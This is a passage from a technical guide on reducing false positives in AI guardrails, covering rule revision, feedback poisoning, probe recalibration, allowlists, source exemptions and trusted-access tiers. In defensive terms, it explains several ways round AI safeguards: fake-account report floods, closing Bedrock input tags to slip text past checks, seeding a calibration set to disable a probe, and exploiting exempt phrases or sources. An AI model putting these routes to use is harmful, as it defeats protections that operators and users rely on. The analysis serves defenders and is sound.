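| LiSA, Kim and colleagues | Software, once a day | Enough reports agree with it | F1 of 0.962, compared with 0.818 without LiSA |

The results aren't comparable because each group used its own test prompts. They also provide less evidence about loosening a rule than the table might suggest.

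PolicyGuard's revision took about 15 minutes and added 10 lines, but most of the listed edits were instructions for the judge to block more. One covered test passwords in a realistic format and another Korean confidentiality markings. Eight of the 17 wrong blocks involved realistic test data or Korean words that sound like markings, so these edits may have caused some of those errors. Park and colleagues used only synthetic prompts and did no dedicated testing with attackers.

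Uber's guardrail compares each message with a list of purposes that the agent serves. One round of revision, guided by both missed attacks and false positives, made it stricter while barely affecting harmless users. The figures in the table may be somewhat flattering because they come from the benchmark whose errors guided the revision, although Pal and colleagues also report a held-out validation. Adding a list of forbidden purposes further cut the share of attacks missed, to 2.0%, but raised the false-positive rate to 8.2%. Uber's own production figures show a false-positive rate below 1% and a missed share below 2% across its agents.

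Lattice comes closest to showing that edits can remove false positives safely. During a run of revisions that took 46 minutes and cost about $20, the share of flags that were correct rose from 73% to 91%, and the share of harmful conversations caught rose from 94% to 96%. On 652 unseen conversations, these shares were 90% and 93%. But Broadhurst and colleagues leave tests against sophisticated jailbreaks to future work.

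Lattice's approval test can also accept an edit that lets more attacks through, because F1 can still rise if the edit removes enough wrong flags. Suppose a rule catches 95 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags 20 harmless requests. An edit reduces the wrong flags to 8 but catches only 90 attacks. F1 rises from 0.88 to 0.91, so Lattice would keep the edit even though missed attacks doubled from 5 to 10.

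Broadhurst and colleagues also offer a weighted score. If the score gave double weight to the share of attacks caught, this edit would narrowly fail. Separate limits on missed attacks and false positives are safer, because an improvement in one can't offset a worsening in the other. Uber's preset limits can work this way.

### Reports from dishonest users

At Uber, a user's report can start an investigation but cannot change a live rule. LiSA does let reports change live rules, so its safety depends on how it weighs them.

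If *s* reports support a general policy and *c* contradict it, LiSA models the policy's unknown accuracy with a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. It uses the policy only if the accuracy is at least 0.55 with 95% probability. When no report contradicts the policy, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)), which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A policy therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it.

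This test helps against honest mistakes. When Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA's F1 was 0.917 with the test and 0.854 without it. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but people who want a more lenient filter would all skew the labels in the same direction. The experiment did not cover such deliberate mislabeling, and it only simulated a deployment of five to ten days.

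An attacker could file the five reports from five fake accounts, and LiSA's way of counting makes this easier. LiSA groups all of a day's new reports and counts as support every report that has the same label as the new policy (allow or refuse), whatever its subject. If users filed five reports of wrong blocks in a day and none of missed attacks, a new permissive policy could take effect the next day even if only one of the reports concerned its subject. The narrower rules don't have to pass this test.

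An operator could require more evidence for permissive policies than for strict ones. LiSA allows separate limits for the two, although Kim and colleagues did not establish how well this works. If the limit for permissive policies were 0.9 instead of 0.55, each would need 28 uncontradicted reports. The operator could also count accounts instead of reports and cap how much any one source contributes, as Uber does when sampling traffic for its tests.

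Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what such caps achieve for a simpler learning filter, which flags anything too far from the average of recent traffic. An attacker can send items just inside the limit, each pulling the average slightly towards the planned attack, until the attack passes as normal. If the average covers a fixed number of recent items, the number of items the attacker must send grows only in proportion to the distance the average has to move.

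Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic can cap how far they can ever move the average. Limiting false positives can do the same, presumably because moving the average towards the attack also moves it away from ordinary traffic, some of which the filter then starts to flag. The advice to cap each source's influence and watch for unexplained errors also applies to written rules, though the mathematics doesn't carry over directly.

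Human approval doesn't remove the danger entirely. Kloft and Laskov also mention attackers who send junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the filter off. A team that receives many fake complaints might similarly loosen a rule that was working well.

Claims that feedback steadily improves a filter also deserve some suspicion. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that user feedback cuts its system's false positives by 34% a month, but its experiments section includes no test of this. The paper also claims a false-positive rate below 12%, although the system flagged 78.6% of harmless prompts on one of the three datasets.

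### Two revisions of Fable 5

Anthropic made one of Fable 5's filters stricter and another more permissive within a few months. The June cyber classifier, described earlier, blocked the Amazon bypass in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives in coding. In August, the company rewrote the biology rules, and fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

Each of these figures covers only the error that the revision was meant to reduce. The 99% shows that Anthropic closed a known gap, but not how the classifier would handle the next attack technique or how many programmers it interrupted. A team that adopts a stricter rule after an incident should rerun its harmless prompts and record the increase in false positives, so it can later judge whether the extra protection was worth it.

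The 85% drop in fallbacks for biology users has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't measure how many extra attacks the new rules let through. Fallbacks could drop from 1,000 to about 150 with no extra attacks getting through, or with many. The drop doesn't measure better accuracy either, since much of it presumably came from narrowing the safety margin.

Measuring how much the August revision weakened protection would require running the old and new classifiers on the same forbidden biology requests and comparing their miss rates. A company can publish those two rates without releasing the dangerous prompts. Without the rates, outsiders can tell that the revision helped biologists but not how many more forbidden requests it lets through.

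Anthropic also has to retrain its classifiers when the written rules change. Each new classifier then needs the full set of tests, because retraining can change how it classifies requests that the edit didn't address.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a draft rule catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, if a test of *n* attacks has no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. At the worked example's 1,000 attacks a day, a 1% miss rate would let ten through.

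PolicyGuard shows how this calculation can mislead. The guardrail made no errors of either kind on one set of 217 unseen prompts, so the calculation would put its error rate below 1.4%. On the larger set of 927 prompts, it made 30 errors, or 3.2%. If the true rate had been 3.2% on both sets and the prompts had been independent, the chance of no errors on the 217 would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

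The prompts probably weren't independent. Park and colleagues generated them from templates, changing details such as names, and prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. If the 217 prompts had come from 30 templates, for instance, the limit would be closer to 3/30, or 10%. A team can get a more realistic limit by counting kinds of attack instead of individual prompts.

A test result also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Oblakov and colleagues report that their guard missed 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, about 0.1%. At least 27.1% of that test set overlapped with the guard's training data, so some of the attacks were not new to it. The guard missed about 12% of the same attacks in English, or roughly 530.

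Attackers who adapt are also a problem for both studies. Oblakov and colleagues chose their disguises in advance, but a real attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. If a test finds no successful attacks, the most useful next step is often to have skilled people attack the rule for a fixed number of hours, then report how many attempts they made and any that succeeded.

### When the model changes

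A rule that passed every test can stop working if the model that applies it changes. Park and colleagues gave the same policy to four judging models, which caught between 64.1% and 96.5% of sensitive prompts and had false-positive rates between 1.8% and 14.7%. A team that replaces the judge should therefore repeat the same tests it would run after rewriting the rule.

Some guardrails also depend on the main model. A probe is a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity instead of the text, so an update to that model changes the probe's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the rate again after public model updates. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

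AUROC, a common quality check, would have missed this. It measures how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, and it changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. The update had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, so their order stayed nearly the same while many harmless prompts crossed the fixed threshold. In the first phase of the study, a check that estimated the false-positive rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92% of the damaging changes, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. Changing the main model doesn't cause this problem for classifiers that examine only the user's text, but it may for those that examine the model's answers, since a new model writes differently.

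After the update, the team rescores its stored harmless prompts and moves the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this repair returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons and required no new labels.

However, anyone who can add prompts to the stored collection can use this repair to disable the guardrail. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of 1%, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts become the top ten and raise the threshold to their level. When Shire and Kim tried this, the guardrail flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The team should restrict who can change the stored prompts and test the new threshold on a separate set of known attacks before deploying it.

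## What does an exception list let back in?

Rewriting a rule takes drafting, testing and a gradual release, and in the meantime the guardrail keeps blocking harmless requests. It is quicker to add an exception, which leaves the rule unchanged but makes the guardrail ignore one phrase, document source or application. An exception list, which many products call an allowlist, stores these exceptions. Each entry removes some false positives, but it also lets in every attack that the guardrail would have detected only from the text it now ignores.

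### Masking a phrase

OpenRouter, a service that forwards companies' requests to language models from many providers, documents an optional prompt-injection filter that compares incoming text with more than 30 regular expressions. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that teaches its staff about security. One lesson quotes a phrase that attackers often use, so the filter blocks it, and an administrator adds the phrase to the allowlist.

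From then on, the software looks for the phrase in each message, ignoring capitalization, and replaces it with neutral placeholder text before checking the message against its patterns. The lesson passes because nothing in the altered copy matches. If the message also contains an attack phrase that isn't on the list, the filter still catches it. The placeholder is used only for the check, so the model receives the exempt phrase as written.

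An exception list entry works only if the message contains the exact phrase, and it can't include wildcards. It also has no effect on the detectors for scrambled words or for text encoded as other characters. The filter may therefore block a trainee for mistyping the exempt phrase.

An account can have 200 active entries, about six for every pattern, so the cap does little to limit the damage. The length of each entry matters more. The software masks an entry's text wherever it occurs, so an entry of one common word would hide that word from every pattern that depends on it. If the administrator enters the whole sentence from the lesson instead, the software masks the attack phrase only within that sentence. Entries can be up to 1,000 bytes long, which is enough for most sentences.

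OpenRouter's shortcut for adding exceptions makes broader entries easier to create. From the log of a flagged request, an administrator can add one detected phrase with a click, or select several and add them together. Each entry contains only the words that the patterns recognised, not the sentence around them. Adding an entry this way also takes less effort than checking whether the request was harmless. A separate button marks a detection as a false positive, which gives OpenRouter feedback without exempting anything.

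Companies configure detection separately for each guardrail, but the allowlist applies to every guardrail in the account. By default, the filter checks the text of every message in a request, including the results that tools return. The phrase the company exempted for its lessons is therefore also exempt in its support assistant and in any web page its research agent fetches as text. The research agent may be able to send e-mail, even if the training chatbot has no tools and no secrets to leak.

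The company could instead give the chatbot its own account, so that the entry applies nowhere else, or put the chatbot's guardrail in monitor mode. Monitor mode would remove all the filter's protection from the chatbot but leave the other applications protected. It works only if no stricter guardrail covers the same requests, because OpenRouter applies the most restrictive action when guardrails overlap.

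### Replaying known attacks

A team can measure how many more attacks an exception lets through by rerunning known attacks through the guardrail with the exception switched on. Suppose the guardrail catches 950 of 1,000 attacks without the exception, and 400 of those 950 contain the phrase that the exception masks. With the phrase masked, another rule still catches 340 of the 400, and the other 60 get through.

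| | Without the exception | With the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks caught | 950 | 890 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 110 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 89% |

Counting every attack that contains the phrase would put the loss at 400, nearly seven times the actual figure. The detection rate falls by only six percentage points, but the number of missed attacks more than doubles.

We can judge whether that is acceptable using the values assumed earlier, 10 units of harm for a wrong block and 1,000 for a missed attack. If a service receives 1,000 such attacks a day, the exception adds 60,000 units of harm a day. To offset this, it would have to prevent 6,000 wrong blocks a day, about 60% of the 9,990 in the earlier example. Few phrases cause that many wrong blocks. If the replay had found only two extra misses, preventing 200 wrong blocks a day would have been enough.

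The team should replay its wrongly blocked requests as well as the attacks. A lesson that quotes three attack phrases stays blocked until all three are exempt, so exempting only one could let attacks through without unblocking the lesson.

The guardrail's logs can't replace this test. If a guardrail stops checking at the first match, its log records only that rule and doesn't show whether others would have fired. Two rules may also have matched the same phrase, in which case masking it stops both from firing. With a trained classifier, removing a phrase changes the score of the whole message, and the team can't tell by how much without rerunning the classifier.

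The result could have been anywhere from about 45 to 75 extra misses in 1,000 by chance alone. Attackers' ability to adapt is a larger source of uncertainty, as it is with a rewritten rule. If a quarter of all attacks switched to the same form as the 60 that passed and the rest stayed the same, detection would fall from 89% to about 67%.

### Templates, sources and applications

Phrase-based exceptions are common because they are easy to add, but a team can often choose another kind. The best choice depends largely on who can insert text that the guardrail no longer checks.

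| What the guardrail ignores | Example | Who could place an attack there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phrase | An attack phrase quoted in a security lesson | Anyone who can get text into an application that the exception covers |
| A whole fixed template | The developer's own instructions to the model | Someone who can change the template or pass off other text as part of it |
| A document source | The company's help pages | Anyone who can edit the pages or take over the source |
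| An application | The training chatbot | Anyone who uses it or supplies text to it |

A fixed template is usually the easiest exception to justify. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that developers' instructions can look very much like an attack. A bank's instructions might begin by telling the model that it is a polite banking assistant. A user trying to take over the model might tell it, in the same form, that it is an expert in something else. If the filter checked both texts, it could block the bank's own instructions in every request.

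To prevent this, developers can put tags around the parts of a prompt that they want Bedrock to check. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the guardrail doesn't process anything outside the tags. Leaving the bank's text unchecked loses almost no protection if the text never changes and someone has reviewed it. But if the developer uses the same tag every time, a user who learns it can type the closing tag and put an attack after it, where the guardrail won't check it. AWS therefore recommends a new random tag for each request.

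If a developer forgets the tags, most of Bedrock's filters check the whole prompt, but on the interfaces that use tags, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing. That filter then produces no false positives, so users have no reason to complain. Sending a known attack through the system after each release would reveal the problem.

AWS also suggests leaving search results from trusted documentation unchecked. This is riskier because the text can change after someone has approved the source. A help page may have a comment section, or a company wiki may let every employee and contractor edit it. Prompt injections often arrive in documents, so exempting a source is reasonable for pages that a few people control, but not for a whole intranet.

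Control of a source can also pass to someone else. The network-security company Palo Alto Networks makes a product that blocks traffic to suspicious internet addresses. Its *Report Advanced IP Defense False Positives* explains that cloud providers frequently move addresses between customers, so a legitimate business can inherit the bad reputation of an address's previous user. If the business later gives up the address and an attacker gets it, an exception made for that address could allow traffic to the attacker.

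Some guardrail products have built-in exceptions for certain sources. OpenRouter's filter checks plain text from tools, but it forwards certain search results and documents in providers' own formats unchecked, and it doesn't inspect images or attached files. A team that replays attacks only as ordinary user messages won't find these gaps.

Exempting an application removes the most protection, because the exception covers everything the application handles, including whatever developers add later. For example, a team might exempt an assistant that only answers questions. If developers give it access to customers' files six months later, the exception will still apply.

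### Rare routes and overlapping exceptions

An exception that covers very little ordinary traffic can still admit many attacks. Suppose it covers 0.1% of requests. If attackers behaved like everyone else, only about one in 1,000 attacks would benefit, but an attacker who finds the gap can send all of his attacks through it. The small share of traffic, which teams may cite in the exception's defense, limits only how many false positives it can prevent.

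Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, made an exception of this kind in its web-application firewall, which checks requests to a website for signs of attack. Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo describe it in *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare’s ACME validation logic*. Organisations that issue security certificates confirm that an applicant controls a site by looking for a one-off code at a particular address on it, which ordinary visitors have no reason to use. Firewall features could interfere with this check, so Cloudflare switched some of them off if the code in the request matched a check in progress. That seemed safe because Cloudflare would answer the request itself, without passing it to the customer's server.

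However, the software didn't check that the code belonged to the site in the request. A request with a code issued for a different site could reach the customer's server without passing through the firewall's rules. Researchers from FearsOff reported the flaw in October 2025. Cloudflare now switches the features off only when the code is valid for that site, so it can always answer those requests itself. Cloudflare has no evidence that anyone abused the flaw.

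Cloudflare had a sound reason for the exception, but the condition in its software was broader than the reason. A guardrail team could easily make the same mistake. It might exempt the company's help pages because trusted editors write them, but have the software check only that a page is on the company's domain. If the public user forum is on that domain too, anyone who posts there can get an attack past the guardrail.

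The OWASP Core Rule Set (2021), a free collection of rules for web-application firewalls, had a similar flaw with fewer limits on who could exploit it. Its exclusion packages switch off rules that cause false positives in web applications such as Drupal and WordPress, sometimes only for particular fields at particular addresses. The developers had left a line out of the Drupal package, so its exceptions were active even on sites that had never enabled them. Three of these exceptions stopped the firewall from checking the body of a request, which carries submitted data, if the address ended in a certain way.

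Some web servers ignore the end of an address, so an attacker could add the Drupal ending to the address of a vulnerable program unrelated to Drupal. The firewall would treat the request as a Drupal upload and skip checking its contents, while the server would drop the ending and run the vulnerable program. The developers rated the severity at 8.0 or higher out of 10 on the standard scale for servers with such a weakness, though they knew of no attacks that had used it.

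Outsiders found and reported both flaws, so these cases don't show how often attackers find such gaps first. The Core Rule Set's code is also public, while a company can keep its exception list private. But secrecy only partly protects a phrase list, because attackers can guess which phrases a security-training company would need to exempt and try them.

The losses from small exceptions also add up. If 20 exceptions each let a different 0.5% of attacks through, the guardrail loses 10 percentage points of detection. The combined loss can even exceed the sum of the separate losses. Suppose the team in the replay example considers exempting a second phrase that would let 20 attacks through on its own. Adding the 60 from the first phrase gives 80, so the team expects detection to fall to 87%.

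But suppose that 100 other attacks contain both phrases and nothing else that the guardrail recognises. If only one phrase is exempt, the guardrail still catches all 100 by the other, so testing one exception at a time reveals no losses among them. With both phrases exempt, all 100 get through, and detection falls to 77%. A team should therefore test each new exception by replaying attacks with all the existing exceptions switched on.

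### Exceptions written for a judge

An LLM judge can apply an exception that depends on context, which a phrase list can't. For example, its policy might forbid giving out someone's account details unless the account holder is asking. The judge has to decide whether the exception applies, and may decide wrongly.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot. Each conversation has a policy written at three levels of difficulty. The first level has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, bringing the total to about 29. The third expresses similar rules in invented terms. A model had to identify exactly which rules the conversation broke, typically about six.

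The table gives the share of conversations for which two models got every rule right, first with the whole policy at once and then with one rule at a time.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

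GPT-5.5's score of 35.3% understates how well it judges individual rules, because one mistake among 29 rules makes the whole answer wrong. Assuming its mistakes were independent, it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly both with and without exceptions and conditions. Most of its drop from 54.0% could therefore come from having more rules to check. This explanation doesn't work for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's dedicated judge, because its accuracy per rule fell from about 94% to 87% by the same calculation.

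The dedicated judge did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy that affected it. A team with a smaller judge should therefore keep each exception next to the rule it modifies, and check the most important rules separately. Checking all 29 rules separately would take 29 calls per conversation, which few services could afford.

Exceptions were the largest source of errors at the second level for most models, though they weren't the only addition there. According to Zhang and colleagues, models commonly applied an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, and missed other text that ruled it out. The judge could then excuse a real violation, or report a violation of the exception's own requirements when they didn't apply. A misunderstood exception can therefore add false positives as well as missed attacks.

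An attacker could try to get the judge to excuse a violation by including a phrase that fits the exception. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that would work. Language models also generated its conversations, policies and labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Even so, when a team adds a written exception, its replay should include attacks that falsely appear to meet the exception's condition.

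### Exceptions that outlive their reasons

When the Core Rule Set's developers began repairing the Drupal package, they couldn't remember why its exceptions switched off so much. They spent hours clicking around in Drupal but produced no request that the three exceptions would have matched. They guessed that a few rare add-ons had caused false positives, which they had wanted to get rid of quickly before a release. They deleted the exceptions and warned Drupal users that new false positives might follow.

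PortSwigger's *High-scoring bug went unnoticed due to time and money constraints* reports that the flaw had existed for several years. The developers hoped the communities behind the web applications would help maintain the exclusion packages, but very few people did. Nobody regularly reviewed the existing packages, and in some cases no one on the team used the software a package was for.

Antivirus software has the same problem with exclusions, which are files, folders or programs that it doesn't scan. For years, Microsoft told companies that ran Exchange, its e-mail server software, to set up specific exclusions. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) advised removing four of these, for two folders and two programs. The four exclusions were no longer necessary and could prevent antivirus software from finding web shells and backdoors, which intruders install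 to control a server remotely.

Microsoft had tested removing the exclusions on up-to-date copies of Exchange Server 2019 running its own antivirus product, and found no effect on performance or stability. On those servers, they no longer prevented any problem but could still hide an intruder's files. Because the advice was public, an intruder could also work out in advance which folders many companies didn't scan.

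An exception that nobody needs any more can easily stay in place for years unless the team sets a date to review it, because users have no reason to complain about it as they would about a false positive.

### What to record before approving an exception

For the security lesson, a complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The engineer who runs the training chatbot, by name |
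| Reason | Lesson 4 quotes an attack phrase, with the incident number of the wrong block |
| Scope | The whole sentence from the lesson, in this chatbot only |
| Replay result | Attacks newly missed and harmless requests newly allowed, with all other exceptions on |
| Expiry | 90 days, or the release of a corrected rule if that comes first |
| Logging | Every request that passes only because of the exception |

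As documented, an OpenRouter allowlist entry contains only a phrase and an on/off switch, so the team would have to keep the rest of the record elsewhere.

Finding the cause of a false positive may make an exception unnecessary. Microsoft's *Exclusions overview* warns that an exclusion "creates a protection gap" and advises administrators to look for the cause first. For false positives, it lists exclusions as the last step, after others such as reviewing the alerts and sending the file to Microsoft for analysis. If a guardrail team traces wrong blocks to a faulty update, as OpenAI did with Codex's Guardian check, it can roll back the update instead of adding an exception.

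An exception can turn off more than it appears to. In Microsoft's product, excluding a program from antivirus scans also stops a separate feature from inspecting that program's network traffic. On Linux, one type of exclusion also stops alerts that might have revealed an intrusion. Before approving an exception, the team should check whether it turns off anything else, particularly logging.

Ideally, the guardrail still checks the exempt text but doesn't block it. A pattern-based filter can run once on the masked message to decide what to do and again on the original for the log. Patterns take so little compute that the second run is rarely a burden. The team then has a list of the requests that passed only because of the exception, and reviewers can judge a sample. A sudden rise in these requests may mean attackers have found the gap, while an empty list after 90 days suggests the team can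 delete the exception. Microsoft does something similar with some automatic exclusions on Windows Server, where real-time protection skips the files but later scans still cover them.

Under Palo Alto Networks' procedure, an exception leaves a gap in protection for about as long as the error behind it lasts. The customer exempts one internet address, or just one port at that address, and sends the company evidence that the address is harmless. The customer then watches the logs until the company corrects its data, and removes the exception.

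If an exception expires before the guardrail is repaired, users may find the same requests blocked again. The owner should therefore get a warning beforehand, with a count from the log of the requests the exception still lets through. Renewing the exception should require a new replay, since the attacks and the other exceptions may have changed.

The person who receives the complaints has a motive to approve exceptions quickly, so someone else should preferably approve them. In an emergency, the team could approve an exception for a day and run the replay before extending it.

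### The case for exceptions

Microsoft puts exclusions last, whereas Palo Alto Networks advises customers to create an exception first and investigate afterwards. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an exception for a single address that the customer removes once the false positive is corrected gives up much less protection than leaving a whole folder unscanned indefinitely. If a wrong block is stopping people from working, a narrow, temporary exception is often better than waiting for a new rule.

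Exceptions also have more predictable effects than most other remedies. A new entry in OpenRouter's allowlist takes effect immediately, and an administrator can switch it off just as quickly. The entry changes the verdict only on messages that contain its phrase, while a rewritten rule or retrained classifier can change verdicts on requests that nobody meant to affect.

Tetrate also lists switching to monitor mode as a remedy. In the replay example, that would let all 950 attacks through, while the exception would let 60 through. A team that needs a few weeks to write a better rule would usually be better protected with an exception in the meantime.

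Exceptions can also make a strict rule practical to keep. The OWASP Core Rule Set developers argue that a firewall with no false positives is probably too weak to be much use. They accept that some of their rules will fire on legitimate applications, and switch those rules off only where the problem occurs. Without exclusions, they would have to weaken the rules for every site.

People who can't get an exception may switch the whole filter off, though it is unclear how often this happens. In the example, switching off the filter would let in 950 more attacks, while the exception would let in only 60 more. On this count alone, the exception is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a switch-off by more than about 6 percentage points.

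OpenRouter describes its pattern screening as "a filter, not a security boundary", and tells customers to keep permissions and human approval on the tools a model can use. If the training chatbot has no tools and no confidential data, the 60 extra attacks may achieve very little. The same exception would be much harder to justify for an agent that can make payments.

Being able to reverse an exception helps only if it is someone's job to reverse it. The Core Rule Set's developers could have deleted the three Drupal exceptions at any time, but did so only after Andrew Howe, who worked for another company, wrote to them about the flaw.

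## Can trusted users be exempted instead?

With trusted access, the operator checks who a user is and what work they do, then applies looser guardrails to their account. An exception list instead exempts certain text, whoever sends it. Trusted access suits dual-use requests, because the operator can't determine the sender's purpose from the text alone. But anyone else who gains access to the account also gets the exemption.

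### What identity adds to the text

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this before patching her software, and a thief might send it about code he has stolen. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, a question about how attackers steal login tokens has the same wording whether the user wants to detect the attack or carry it out. In biology, Anthropic points out that the makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

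Identity helps because it changes how likely a request is to be harmful before anyone considers its wording. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests from the general public is an attack, and that asking for an exploit multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. A member of the public's request for an exploit then has about a 2% chance of being an attack, which is above the 1% cut-off calculated earlier, so the guardrail should block it. If only 1 in 50,000 requests from verified security staff is an attack, the same request from them has about a 0.04% chance of being one, so the guardrail should allow it.

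An identity check is better evidence than a typed claim that the work is authorised, because an impostor would need false documents or someone else's account to pass it. But it doesn't show whose system the user is about to test, and a verified tester may have permission to attack one company's network but not another's. Anthropic therefore asks in-house red teams (staff who imitate attackers to test their employer's defences) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though it has to take much of this on trust.

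### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals had a single level of access and covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced it. All three include recent Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
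| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester is still subject to the usual safeguards on virology.

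Applicants need a physical photo ID, such as a passport, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes the security work and accepts the terms.

Anthropic asks for more evidence before it grants Red Team Access. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered as a business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it can't do in the tier below.

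The login rules also get stricter with each tier. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

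Anthropic normally stores participants' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work.

In October, Anthropic aimed to reply to all applicants within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. It has since replaced that with the separate targets in the table. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. An organisation that qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

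Approval covers an organisation's own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or get its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. It can remove a company that serves customers without approval.

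### OpenAI, the life sciences and Azure

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that Daybreak followed in May, and that OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. OpenAI now describes Daybreak as its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, includes specialised cyber models, and is open only to approved organisations.

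Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A defender with Blue access has to choose between GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards and an earlier model, such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its Mythos models, which should be an advantage, but neither company says in its tier descriptions how many legitimate requests its safeguards still block.

Daybreak access is off by default, and users switch it on when they need it. Programmers can set the access level in each API request. With some earlier models, a request that didn't specify a level got the highest one available to the user, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards. This is a good design because it limits the exemption to the work that needs it rather than covering everything an approved person does.

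Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and at least one physical security key. OpenAI lets them test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Participants can't resell their access or build it into products for customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, a counterpart to its cyber programme for security staff, gives biologists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. It would be the natural route for the toxicologist whose work triggers Fable 5's fallback. When Anthropic described the program in September 2026, it had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety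 and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of trouble.

Microsoft lets customers of Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, apply for modified guardrails. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes an unsuccessful application. Bell's startup handles sensitive material and had already loosened its filter to block only content rated high-risk. The filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk, even after the startup removed the doubtful passages. Microsoft rejected the startup's application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status at the time.

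This is one customer's account, and it doesn't include the prompt or Microsoft's side. If it is accurate, the stated reason for the refusal was the startup's status as a customer, not its identity or purpose, so better evidence that the work was legitimate would not have helped. By contrast, OpenAI says a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

### Four ways an exemption can go wrong

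An attacker who can't get past the ordinary guardrail may try to obtain an exempt account instead. The main ways to do this require different controls.

| Risk | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief takes over an account | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, approved network addresses | The thief controls an approved user's computer |
| An insider misuses access | Background checks, limits on users, monitoring | The misuse looks like permitted work |
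| A user passes access on | Approval for one organisation only, a ban on resale, separate approval for customer services | An employee runs requests for an outsider |
| The operator approves the wrong applicant | Photo ID, evidence that reviewers can check independently, power to withdraw access | A real company hides its purpose |

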